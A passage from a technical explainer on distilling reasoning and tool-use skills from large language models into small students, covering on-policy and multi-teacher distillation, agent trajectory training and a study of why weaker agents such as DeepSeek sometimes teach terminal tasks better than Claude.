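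The source of the questions made the biggest difference. With R1 writing all the answers, the best source of programming questions gave an average of 38.8 and the worst 21.6. Mixing many sources lowered the average, from 41.3 with the two best programming sources to 36.4 with the sixteen best. It also helped to select questions that a cheap model rated as difficult or answered at length. The team could easily enlarge a dataset by asking each question 16 times and training on all the answers, with little or no drop in scores.

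Checking the answers turned out to be unnecessary. In mathematics, a student trained on a set that GPT had verified scored 40.0, while one trained on a random selection of the same size scored 41.6. The s1 data also support this, since only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. A trace with a wrong answer can still contain hundreds of sound steps, and a student seems to learn mostly from those. Distillers therefore don't need questions with known answers, which makes distillation cheaper.

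Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 was the stronger model. R1 beat it by 9 points on one programming test, 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 points on a set of engineering entrance questions. Students trained on QwQ's traces for programming questions averaged 44.2, against 42.3 with R1's traces and 29.0 with those of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For mathematics questions, the averages were 44.2, 41.6 and 30.6. QwQ's text may have been easier to learn because QwQ and the student come from the same family of models, but the experiments did not isolate the cause. Muennighoff and colleagues were also surprised to find that Claude 3.7 was a worse teacher than R1.

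Guha and colleagues had QwQ write 1.2 million examples for the final dataset: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The resulting student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, 15 points more than DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Guha and colleagues also reported a 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond, based on their own measurement of 33.2% for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to under five points.

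### Whether the base model could already reason

Muennighoff and colleagues thought that 1,000 examples were too few to teach a model to reason. They suggested that the trillions of tokens in its pretraining data already contained plenty of reasoning, and that fine-tuning just "activates" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from their result.

DeepSeek's RL run and the first version of s1 both started from versions of Qwen2.5-32B, but the RL run used no teacher text and s1 used 1,000 teacher traces. The RL run scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, while s1 scored 50.0%, 92.6% and 56.6%. Since such different methods produced similar scores, the scores probably depend largely on the base model.

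The same family of model performed better when trained on R1's traces than on Gemini's, even with the same 1,000 questions, and by DeepSeek's measurements it performed better still with 800,000 examples. Smaller models also need far more data. Guha and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter students kept improving as the dataset grew, and that training on their large dataset worked better than training on small curated ones, including s1's. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on traces from OpenThoughts3, its score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples after the first 50,000 to 100,000.

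So a strong base model may need only a little training to bring out abilities it already has, while a small one still has a lot to learn. The experiments on SmolLM3 also suggested this. Some of a base model's existing abilities may themselves come from distillation. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put reasoning traces into midtraining, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's RL experiment on the Qwen math model partly controls for this, because that model came out before o1, the first of the new reasoning models. It improved without such traces, but only to 22.3%.

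### On-policy distillation

All of these students learned from text their teachers wrote, which creates a mismatch between training and use. In training, the student predicts the next token of a good trace, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Suppose that once in every 10,000 tokens, on average, the student makes an error its teacher never would. A trace of 6,000 tokens then has a 45% chance of containing at least one such error, which puts the student in a situation its training examples never covered. More errors become likely, and the student may drift further and further from anything it has learned.

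On-policy distillation corrects this by letting the student write and the teacher mark. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the procedure in steps:

1. The student attempts a problem, and the software records the probability p(y) that the student gave to each token y it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the same text and computes q(y), its own probability for each of those tokens. It writes nothing, so it can handle the whole text in one pass.
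3. Each token gets the score ln q(y) − ln p(y), which is negative if the student rated the token more highly than the teacher did.
4. An RL algorithm makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

In the earlier example of the command that starts with "git", the probabilities are the same as before, but the student now chooses the token, unlike in SFT.

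| Token the student writes | Teacher | Student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| status | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.336 |
| diff | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 |
| show | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 |

Unlike in SFT, the student gets a push in the right direction whichever token comes up. Weighted by how often the student writes each one, the scores average −0.092. With the sign reversed, this is the per-token loss, called the reverse KL divergence:

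KL(p‖q) = Σₖ p(k) · ln(p(k)/q(k)) ≈ 0.092 nats

Ordinary distillation uses the forward divergence, which is weighted by the teacher's probabilities and so penalises the student most for neglecting something the teacher might write. A small student then tends to spread its probability over more behaviours than it can master. The reverse divergence penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, so the student can settle on one good way of solving a problem. However, it only scores tokens the student writes, so developers usually run SFT first to bring the student's text close enough to the teacher's.

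Ordinary RL also trains on the student's own attempts, but it typically gives one reward per attempt, which doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the finer signal from a teacher with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A student with 4 billion parameters treated it as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher gave low probabilities to the words that began each misguided line of reasoning, so the student received a penalty there. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the arithmetic before it.

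### What the method costs

Alibaba used this method for its smaller Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it took a tenth of the processor time of the full four-stage training used for the flagship models. The report also compares on-policy distillation with RL, starting both from the same student after initial training on teacher text.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Processor-hours |
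|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

At two dollars per GPU-hour, the RL run would cost about $36,000 and the distillation run $3,600. Like DeepSeek's comparison, this one leaves out the most expensive part, training the teacher, because Alibaba already had a strong one with the same tokenizer.

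In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with its own training service. Its researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps. The researchers estimated that supervised fine-tuning alone would have needed 2 million examples to reach 70%. They also estimated that it would have taken 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the teacher's text already existed, or about 30 times as much including the computation to generate that text.

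Those figures cover only the climb from 60% to 70%, and the researchers extrapolated the compute for the SFT route without running it. Including the first 400,000 examples in both totals reduces the overall saving to about 3.4 times if generating the teacher's text is not counted, and 4.4 times if it is. That is still substantial, but the more efficient method can start only after a large amount of SFT.

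Researchers are still working out when the method fails. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of later research, describes the token-by-token estimate as surprisingly brittle on long tasks. One likely reason is that the teacher has rarely encountered text it would not generate, so its probabilities are less reliable after a long series of student mistakes. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, also consider it unclear when the per-token signal helps or harms.

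### Several teachers for one student

Large developers now use on-policy distillation to combine skills as well as to shrink models. RL for mathematics can damage a model's writing, and training skills one after another risks losing the earlier ones. *MOPD* (2026), short for multi-teacher on-policy distillation, describes a way to avoid this. Separate teams train one specialist per subject. The student then attempts problems from all subjects, and the specialist in each problem's subject scores the attempt.

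In an experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the combined student closed 91–95% of the gap to its specialist teachers in every subject. It beat the next-best method by 5.5 points on a normalised scale. The other methods included RL on all subjects at once, RL on one subject after another, and averaging the specialists' parameters. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, trained with the same process, matched or exceeded the relevant specialist on most tests.

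The method works best when the specialists and the student all descend from the same model, and *MOPD* calls this critical for stable training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one remedy for teachers of different origin. Instead of copying the teacher's logits t, the student copies how they changed during the teacher's specialist training:

target logits = s₀ + (t − t₀)

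where s₀ stands for the student's logits before distillation and t₀ for the teacher's before it specialised. This requires access to two versions of the teacher, which an outsider rarely has even for open-weight models.

*Open-MOPD* (2026) found large differences in how well a 3-billion-parameter student learned each subject, even when every problem went to the right teacher. The loss is summed over tokens, so subjects with long answers dominate training. At the answer lengths in DeepSeek's dataset, a mathematics example would count more than four times as much as a general one.

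### Why closed teachers are out of reach

On-policy distillation requires q(y), the probability the teacher assigns to a token the student wrote. The distiller can compute it directly with an open-weight teacher, but most closed APIs do not supply it. Google's Vertex AI returns some token probabilities, but only for text that Gemini generates.

A distiller could in principle send Gemini the student's text up to each token and request the next token. For a trace of 6,000 tokens, this would take 6,000 requests and about 18 million input tokens, whereas a downloaded model needs one pass over the 6,000 tokens. The student's token would also have to be among the 20 alternatives that Google returns, and both models would have to split the text into tokens at the same places.

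A distiller with only text access can still have a closed model grade or correct the student's attempts, but this gives a much coarser signal. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* is one attempt to adapt the method to such teachers. For most outsiders, the practical route is SFT on a closed model's text, followed by RL or by on-policy distillation from an open-weight model. Closed providers now also hide their models' reasoning, so the best methods for distilling it work mainly on a developer's own models and open-weight ones.

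### Small reasoning models in late 2026

By 2026 on-policy distillation had become routine. Besides the models from Xiaomi, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek mentioned earlier, *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models trained with the multi-teacher form. Small groups can also use the tools. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes open training software that the team used to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on a single machine with eight processors. The model learned to reason more briefly without losing accuracy, and the teacher's scores were the only reward.

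Small models caught up with the original R1 in school mathematics long ago. Thinking Machines Lab reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which DeepSeek distilled from its May 2025 update of R1, scored 86% on AIME 2024. The original R1, more than 80 times as large, scored 79.8%. AIME 2024 is therefore of little use for measuring how far a small model is from the frontier in late 2026.

Knowledge is harder to pass on this way. Guha and colleagues measured scores of 10.2% for OpenThinker3-7B and 12.7% for a comparison model with no reasoning training on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which tests specialist knowledge in many fields. OpenThinker3-7B's average over all twelve tests, however, was more than twice the comparison model's. On-policy distillation is unlikely to fix this, because it can only adjust the probabilities of text the student already writes.

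The students also learned little about acting as agents. Most of DeepSeek's training examples were single questions with single answers, and R1 itself could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, so its traces could hardly teach students to use them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, R1 fixed 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks the long reasoning. DeepSeek attributed the limited gain to the slowness of testing such fixes, which had kept it from running much RL on software engineering.

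## Small models trained on tool-use trajectories

DeepSeek's distilled students had to recall every fact and do every calculation without tools, and a model with a few billion parameters is bad at both. An agent can look up facts and run calculations as code, so a small student that copies its teacher's use of tools has much less to memorize.

Researchers first got large models to use tools through prompts alone. ReAct (2023) introduced the format in which a model alternates between written thoughts and actions. Most models had not been trained on this format, so FireAct, later that year, fine-tuned models on trajectories that GPT-4 had written. CodeAct (2024) then made each action a short Python program. According to Kang and colleagues, FireAct and similar projects mostly trained models with at least 7 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues tried training models with as few as half a billion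 parameters on trajectories.

### What the student learns to write

Kang and colleagues write a trajectory as a series of T steps, each with a thought r, an action a and an observation o:

τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂) … (r_T, a_T, o_T)

For a question x, the loss on one trajectory is

L = −Σₜ ln p(rₜ, aₜ | x, r₁, a₁, o₁ … rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

This is the usual SFT loss, except that the sum skips the observations. The observations still appear to the right of the bar, so the student conditions on each one when it predicts the next thought. An invented trajectory for the question "How many days did Queen Victoria reign?" shows which tokens contribute to the loss.

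| Part | Text | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many days did Queen Victoria reign? | No |
| Thought 1 | I need the dates on which her reign began and ended. | Yes |
| Action 1 | `print(web_search("Queen Victoria reign dates"))` | Yes |
| Observation 1 | Victoria was queen from 20 June 1837 until her death on 22 January 1901. | No |
| Thought 2 | I can subtract the first date from the second. | Yes |
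| Action 2 | `from datetime import date; print((date(1901, 1, 22) - date(1837, 6, 20)).days)` | Yes |
| Observation 2 | 23226 | No |
| Thought 3 | Her reign lasted 23,226 days. | Yes |
| Action 3 | `final_answer("23,226")` | Yes |

If the loss covered tool outputs, the student would practise predicting Victoria's dates from a search query. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, exclude tool outputs because they want the student to learn to reason, and memorising what a tool returned doesn't help with that. A student trained on tool outputs might also start inventing search results. With those outputs masked, it practises copying two dates from a search result into a calculation, which works for any monarch.

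Some training software also weights the remaining tokens unequally. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that gives tool calls twice the weight of reasoning, because a malformed call does more damage than a poorly worded sentence.

### Two thousand trajectories

Kang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, as the teacher and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters as the students. The teacher tried 3,000 training questions once each: 1,000 from HotpotQA, whose questions each require two linked facts, and 2,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers discarded trajectories with wrong answers, which left about 2,000. The agents could run Python and search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and could take at most five steps. Training adjusted only a small set of added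 parameters and ran on four A100 GPUs, which many university groups can afford.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the students on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning without tools. One version of this baseline added Wikipedia passages to the prompt. They tested all the models on four factual and four mathematical benchmarks, six of which supplied no training questions.

The teacher solved 71.1% of the harder MATH training problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but only 58.4% when it worked as an agent. Kang and colleagues noticed that its ordinary reasoning tended to open with a plan ("To solve this problem, we need to identify..."), while the agent often went straight to execution ("I will calculate the sum..."). So they put the first step of the teacher's ordinary reasoning at the start of the agent's first thought and let the agent continue from there. This "first-thought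 prefix" raised the agent's score to 67.1%. The prefix is needed only to produce training data, not to run the student.

The student models learned to plan. One test problem was to find the most that a certain matrix can stretch a vector. A 3-billion-parameter student trained without the prefix computed the matrix's eigenvalues and answered 2, while the version trained with it identified the largest singular value as the quantity needed and correctly answered 4.

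A drawback of planning from memory is that students trained with the prefix searched less. Asked who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived, one of them wrote "Euclid" without looking it up and searched for where Euclid lived. It found an article on Euclid, Ohio, and answered Moses Cleaveland. A student trained without the prefix searched for the founder of geometry first, which led it to Alexandria and Alexander the Great.

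The paper's other addition, self-consistent action generation, deals with failing code, a common problem in small models. At each step, the student writes eight candidate thoughts and actions. The harness runs them all, discards any that cause an error and keeps one whose result is the most common. With only four candidates that produced 12, 12, 15 and an error, for example, the agent would continue with one of the 12s. Running every candidate is safe for searches and calculations, but an agent that sends emails could send eight in a single step.

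### How far the small agents got

The table gives each student's average score over the eight benchmarks.

| Student | Reasoning only | Reasoning with Wikipedia passages | Agent | Agent with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

Each agent in the last column did at least as well as the next larger student trained on reasoning alone. The 7-billion-parameter agent also beat its 32-billion-parameter teacher when the teacher worked without tools and scored 39.5, but not when it worked as an agent and scored 46.0. Kang and colleagues say their agents match or beat models two to four times larger.

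The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they got eight tries at every step and the reasoning students got one. With the first-thought prefix but only one try, the agents scored 19.9, 29.1, 34.4 and 42.3. The smallest agent then scored below the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning student, but the other three comparisons had the same result as before.

Training also mattered much more for the smallest models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.5 as an agent without training, already above its reasoning-trained version, so access to tools alone accounts for a good part of the agent's lead. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 7.9 as an agent. Small models often wrote code that the harness couldn't parse or run. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 trajectories raised its score to 28.0.

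The reasoning baseline was weak, too. Training on the teacher's reasoning raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score only from 20.3 to 21.2 and slightly lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's. Qwen's developers had already trained these models heavily on worked mathematics, and the teacher wrote ordinary short reasoning rather than long traces like R1's. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of AIME 2024 without tools, while the 7-billion-parameter agent used a Python interpreter and solved 15.6% of a larger set of AIME problems. The two sets don't differ enough to explain the gap.

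Most of the improvement came from looking things up. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the full method beat reasoning alone by 13.0 points on the factual benchmarks and 4.8 on the mathematical ones. On the MATH test problems, the two larger students trained on reasoning alone scored higher than the agents. One agent was asked for the arcsine of −1/2 in radians. Its code correctly returned −0.5236, but the agent converted this to 5π/6 instead of −π/6.

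Kang and colleagues say their method does not directly improve a small model's core reasoning, and they suggest RL with tools as the next step. They also used only one teacher, one family of models and one trajectory per question, and left out agents that browse web pages or operate a desktop. A five-step trajectory is also very short by the standards of software work.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

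The drift that affects students trained only on their teacher's text gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose that a student has a probability ε of departing from the teacher's behaviour at each step, as long as it is in a situation the teacher would also have reached. By step t, the chance that it has already gone astray is at most (t − 1)ε. In the worst case, every step after that is wrong. Over a task of H steps, the expected number of extra wrong steps is then at most

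Σₜ (t − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2

With ε at 2%, this comes to 0.56 for a task of 8 steps and 15.6 for a task of 40. If the student erred at the same 2% rate even in situations created by its own mistakes, the bound would fall to εH, or 0.16 and 0.8. That is a big "if", since getting a student to recover from its own mistakes is the hard part, and Lyu and colleagues describe the better bound as conditional. On-policy distillation addresses the problem but requires the teacher's probabilities. SCoRe, the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, needs only text from the teacher:

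1. The student learns the format by imitating complete teacher trajectories for about a fifth of the tasks.
2. It attempts new tasks by itself. When it gets one wrong, the teacher compares the attempt with the known answer, finds the first bad step and rewrites only that step.
3. The student carries on from the corrected step. The teacher can step in again, up to five times, and the researchers keep the attempt if the student finally succeeds.
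4. Half of the corrected attempts go into SFT. The other half provide starting points for RL, in which the student resumes just before its original mistake.

In RL, the student gets the main reward for a correct final answer. Otherwise, it gets 0.5 for reproducing the teacher's correction, or 0.1 for a well-formed step that avoids the earlier mistake.

In one geometry problem, the student picked the wrong pair of equal angles in an isosceles triangle and calculated an angle of 135°. The teacher replaced that step with the right pair, which gave 22.5°, and the student finished the problem correctly without more help. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction, at an average of 811 tokens in mathematics and 1,260 in search.

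A 7-billion-parameter student with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as its teacher averaged 52.3 on eight mathematical and factual benchmarks. The teacher averaged 51.1, and a student trained to imitate complete trajectories for the same number of tasks averaged 43.0. The first student had an advantage over the teacher because it was trained on questions from some of the same datasets, while the teacher worked from a prompt.

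RL produced most of the gain. SFT on the corrected attempts raised the student's score only to 46.1, and ordinary RL after plain imitation reached 48.2 without any corrections. So the teacher's corrections added perhaps four points to what a student can learn from trial and error.

Some of that improvement does look like better problem-solving. Lyu and colleagues set aside 200 tasks that the student had failed even after repeated corrections. After RL, it solved about a quarter of them. The researchers reviewed 50 such newly solvable tasks and attributed only 12% to unstable output, such as a tool call that happened to be well formed this time. More often, the student had found a better strategy, such as running one more search to check an answer before submitting it.

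### Rewards based on the teacher's choice of tools

A teacher can also guide RL without correcting anything. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, found that small models respond badly to the obvious rewards. When only the final answer counted, the student gradually stopped using tools. When it had to reproduce the teacher's exact sequence of calls, it kept using them but made more and more invalid calls. Their compromise adds up three rewards, each worth 0 or 1 before weighting:

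R = w_c · R_c + w_a · R_a + w_v · R_v

The student receives R_c for a correct answer, R_a for using the same set of tools as the teacher in any order, and R_v if all its calls run without error. R_a is still fairly strict, since a student that finds a shorter solution with fewer tools doesn't receive it.

Choi and colleagues trained students only on mathematics, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, then tested them on BFCL-v4, a benchmark of calls to functions the students had never seen. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 26.4 before training, 26.5 after imitating the teacher's trajectories, and 33.5 with Choi and colleagues' method. This contradicts Kang and colleagues less than it seems to, because Kang's students faced new questions but kept the same two tools. What students learn by imitation seems to transfer much better to new questions than to new tools.

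The teacher contributed little to that result, however, as RL on final answers alone reached 32.9. The extra rewards helped more on mathematics (28.6 versus 26.1) and on questions that require retrieval (20.7 versus 18.9). The method assumes a student that can already make working tool calls, and Choi and colleagues tested it only in a controlled sandbox.

Very small students may need the teacher more, because they rarely succeed by chance and so have few successes to learn from. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints*, trained a half-billion-parameter student on its own attempts and had the teacher score the tokens of only the poor ones. They also kept training the student on the teacher's demonstrations. It scored 19.0 on BFCL-v4, compared with 14.7 after SFT and 10.7 after RL alone. Having the teacher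 score every attempt lowered its score to 16.5. On the same benchmark, the method made almost no difference for a 3-billion-parameter student, which scored 25.39 with it and 25.37 with SFT followed by RL.

### Teacher memories without training

A teacher's trajectories can help a student that isn't trained on them. In *Agent Memory Distillation* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026), the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, turns its successful trajectories into notes, and the harness puts the relevant notes into the student's prompt. The student's parameters never change, so this is distillation only in a loose sense.

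There are three kinds of notes. A workflow note describes in prose how to approach a whole task. A subtask note contains working code for one part of it, such as logging in to a service, and what the code returned. The student gets both before it starts. A function note shows a successful use of a single function, and the harness adds it only when the student's call to that function fails.

The notes raised the accuracy of four students with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters by an average of 27.2 points on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email and payments. The average gains were 11.2 points on an earlier version of BFCL and 3.4 on ToolSandbox, a conversational test. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 14.9% to 49.4% on AppWorld, just below GPT-5-mini's 50.0%.

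But in those tests, the notes came from the same tasks that the student then attempted, so the student could have been reading a record of the solution. Kim and colleagues checked this by building the notes from 70% of the tasks and testing on the rest. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld still rose from 16.1% to 41.1%. Its gain on BFCL shrank more, from 23.0 points to 14.5.

The notes worked best when they were short and concrete. The same student's AppWorld score fell from 49.4% to 23.2% when the subtask notes were rewritten as prose, and to 33.3% when it retrieved five of them for each part of a task instead of one.

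## Whether a stronger teacher makes a better agent

The strongest available agent is not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues had already found that QwQ-32B taught reasoning better than R1, a stronger model. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, June 2026) reported a starker case among agents that work in a terminal. Claude Opus 4.6's students performed worst, even though it was by far the strongest of the four teachers.

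### Four teachers on the same tasks

The researchers, from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, first needed thousands of tasks that a program could check. In their pipeline, Terminal-Lego, Claude Opus 4.6 used each StackOverflow question to write an instruction, input files, a reference solution and tests. The pipeline then set up the task in an isolated Linux system, ran the solution and checked it with the tests. Of 36,846 candidates, 15,389 passed.

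All four teachers worked in Terminus-2, a harness whose only tool is a terminal. At each turn, the model writes a short analysis, a plan and some commands, and the harness returns the terminal's output. Yang and colleagues took 8,100 tasks that every teacher had solved and used SFT to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B separately on each teacher's trajectories. They tested the students three times on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 handmade tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

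| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per trajectory | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The models trained on each teacher's outputs all beat the two base models, which scored only 2.5% and 3.4%. Elsewhere, the paper reports Claude's official score with this harness as 62.9%, still far ahead of the others.

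The gap between Claude's students and DeepSeek's is about five points, or four to five tasks out of 89. Yang and colleagues give no margins of error. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) also ran this benchmark three times per student and found standard errors of roughly 1 to 1.7 points at similar scores. With errors of that size, the five-point gap is probably real, but DeepSeek's 1.1-point lead over GLM-5 could easily be chance.

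### The Targeted Observation Ratio

Yang and colleagues think DeepSeek was the better teacher because it checked its environment more. It listed directories, read files before changing them and inspected the results, while Claude tended to go straight to the edit. Copying these checks gives a student a routine it can use on systems it has never seen, rather than just one solution.

To measure this habit, they sort commands into observations, such as `ls` (list a directory) and `cat` (print a file), and actions, which change something or run a program. The Targeted Observation Ratio (TOR) is the share of actions that follow an observation of a related path:

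TOR = (actions with an earlier observation of a related path) / (all actions)

Suppose an agent has to repair a script called `report.py` and issues these commands:

| Command | Type | Supported by an earlier observation? |
|---|---|---|
| `cat report.py` | Observation | n/a |
| `sed -i 's/;/,/' report.py` | Action | Yes, the agent had read the file |
| `mkdir /data/output` | Action | No |
| `python3 report.py` | Action | Yes, the agent had read the script |
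| `rm /tmp/old.csv` | Action | No |
| `cat /data/output/totals.csv` | Observation | n/a |

Two of the four actions have support, so the TOR is 50%. Real values are much lower: 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek.

The final `cat` in the example adds nothing to TOR because no action follows it. When DeepSeek mixed observations and actions in one turn, it most often looked only after acting (48% of such turns, against 30% in which it looked only before). As a measure of checking, TOR therefore captures inspection before an action better than verification after it.

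### The tests of the explanation

In the most direct test, the researchers used two lines in the prompt to tell Claude to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before it started writing, then collected new trajectories on the same 8,100 tasks. Claude's TOR rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32-billion-parameter student gained about four points to reach 19.5%, matching GLM-5's student. Claude's own success rate on the full task set also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%. The instruction removed most of Claude's disadvantage as a teacher, although its TOR was still only half of DeepSeek's.

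For the masking test, Yang and colleagues took DeepSeek's trajectories and excluded from the loss every turn that contained only observations. The students still saw those turns and their results as context, but were not trained to write them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8% and the smaller one's from 10.5% to 3.8%. But masking also cut the average number of turns the students trained on from 7.3 to 4.4. They did not mask an equal number of action turns for comparison, so part of the drop may come from training on fewer turns.

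A finer version of the experiment masked the same number of turns in each condition. The larger student's score fell to 17.2% with half of the targeted observations masked, 19.1% with random observations masked, and 19.7% with untargeted ones masked. This order fits the theory, but the targeted and random results are less than two tasks apart.

The researchers also compared trajectories from the same teacher. DeepSeek attempted 1,100 hard tasks five times each, and the researchers trained on the successful attempts with the highest or the lowest TOR. The larger student scored 14.6% when trained on the highest-TOR attempts, 11.8% on the lowest-TOR attempts and 13.8% on a random selection.

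Yang and colleagues used the same attempts to test whether longer trajectories teach more. The longest successes, averaging 12.2 turns, gave a slightly weaker student than the shortest, averaging 8.9 (12.7% versus 13.9%), and they concluded that length was not decisive. But even the shortest set averaged more than twice Claude's 3.8 turns, so the test doesn't cover very short trajectories. Raoof and colleagues discarded trajectories with fewer than five turns, a filter that would have removed many of Claude's. With the total number of training tokens unchanged, this raised a student's Terminal-Bench score from 7.1% to 10.9%.

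DeepSeek's advantage as a teacher did not depend on showing students how to recover from errors. On 1,700 tasks where no teacher's terminal displayed an error message, DeepSeek's larger student scored 19.1%, compared with 10.5% for Claude's.

Finally, Yang and colleagues trained the students on 2,500 trajectories in which DeepSeek had failed. The smaller student reached only 3.5%, but the larger one scored 16.1%, about the same as when it was trained on 8,100 of Claude's successful trajectories. They take this as evidence that a student can learn from a sound procedure even when the result is wrong. But the tasks DeepSeek failed were also harder, and students may learn more from hard tasks regardless of which model attempts them.

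### What the matched tasks leave out

Using only tasks that every teacher solved makes the comparison fair in one respect, because no teacher benefits from having easier tasks or more of them. But it also removes the tasks on which a stronger teacher has the most to offer. Claude solved 88.7% of the full set, so the comparison leaves out more than 5,000 of its successes. At least several hundred of those must have been on tasks that DeepSeek failed.

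The full set itself gave Claude little chance to demonstrate its greater ability. DeepSeek solved about 84% of it, only five points less than Claude, compared with a 30-point gap on Terminal-Bench. Claude had also written the tasks, so it may have needed to explore the files less because they were laid out as it would expect.

The experiment therefore shows only which agent's records make better training data when both agents can do the task. Testing whether Claude's extra ability makes it a better teacher would require training one student on Claude's successes at tasks DeepSeek failed, and another on DeepSeek's failures at the same tasks. Yang and colleagues trained only the second student.

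The choice of tasks probably doesn't fully explain this, because Raoof and colleagues got a similar result without describing any such restriction. They gave five teachers the same mix of tasks, collected 10,000 trajectories from each and trained Qwen3-8B on them. TBLite is an easier stand-in for Terminal-Bench.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 bugs) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
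| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest agent of the five but the worst teacher on every test. Among the open-weight teachers, strength did help with fixing software bugs. Students of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 had a success rate about five percentage points higher than students of the older GLM-4.7.

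### How much of Claude's reasoning was in the data

Claude and GPT-5.3-Codex are also alike in that their developers withhold the models' raw reasoning. A trajectory without the reasoning may be poor training data however good the agent is. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, considers data without reasoning tokens very hard to train on.

Yang and colleagues do not state whether Claude's "thinking" mode was on. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, it is off in Opus 4.6 unless the request turns it on, and Harbor's *Terminus-2* shows that the harness leaves its thinking settings empty by default. If the researchers kept these defaults, the students saw all the analysis and planning Claude wrote, but they learned from Claude in a weaker mode. If thinking was on, the data contained at most Anthropic's summary of that thinking.

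Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Claude became a much better teacher when told to inspect files first. A visible reasoning trace doesn't guarantee a good teacher either. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a study of question answering rather than agents, compared students trained on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a middling teacher produced the best, at 22.8. The students wrote traces about as long as their teachers' but didn't match their performance.

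The problem is likely to be worse with newer Claude models. Anthropic's documentation says that customers cannot turn off thinking in Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, and that the thinking text comes back empty unless they ask for a summary.

### Habits, fit and the student's starting point

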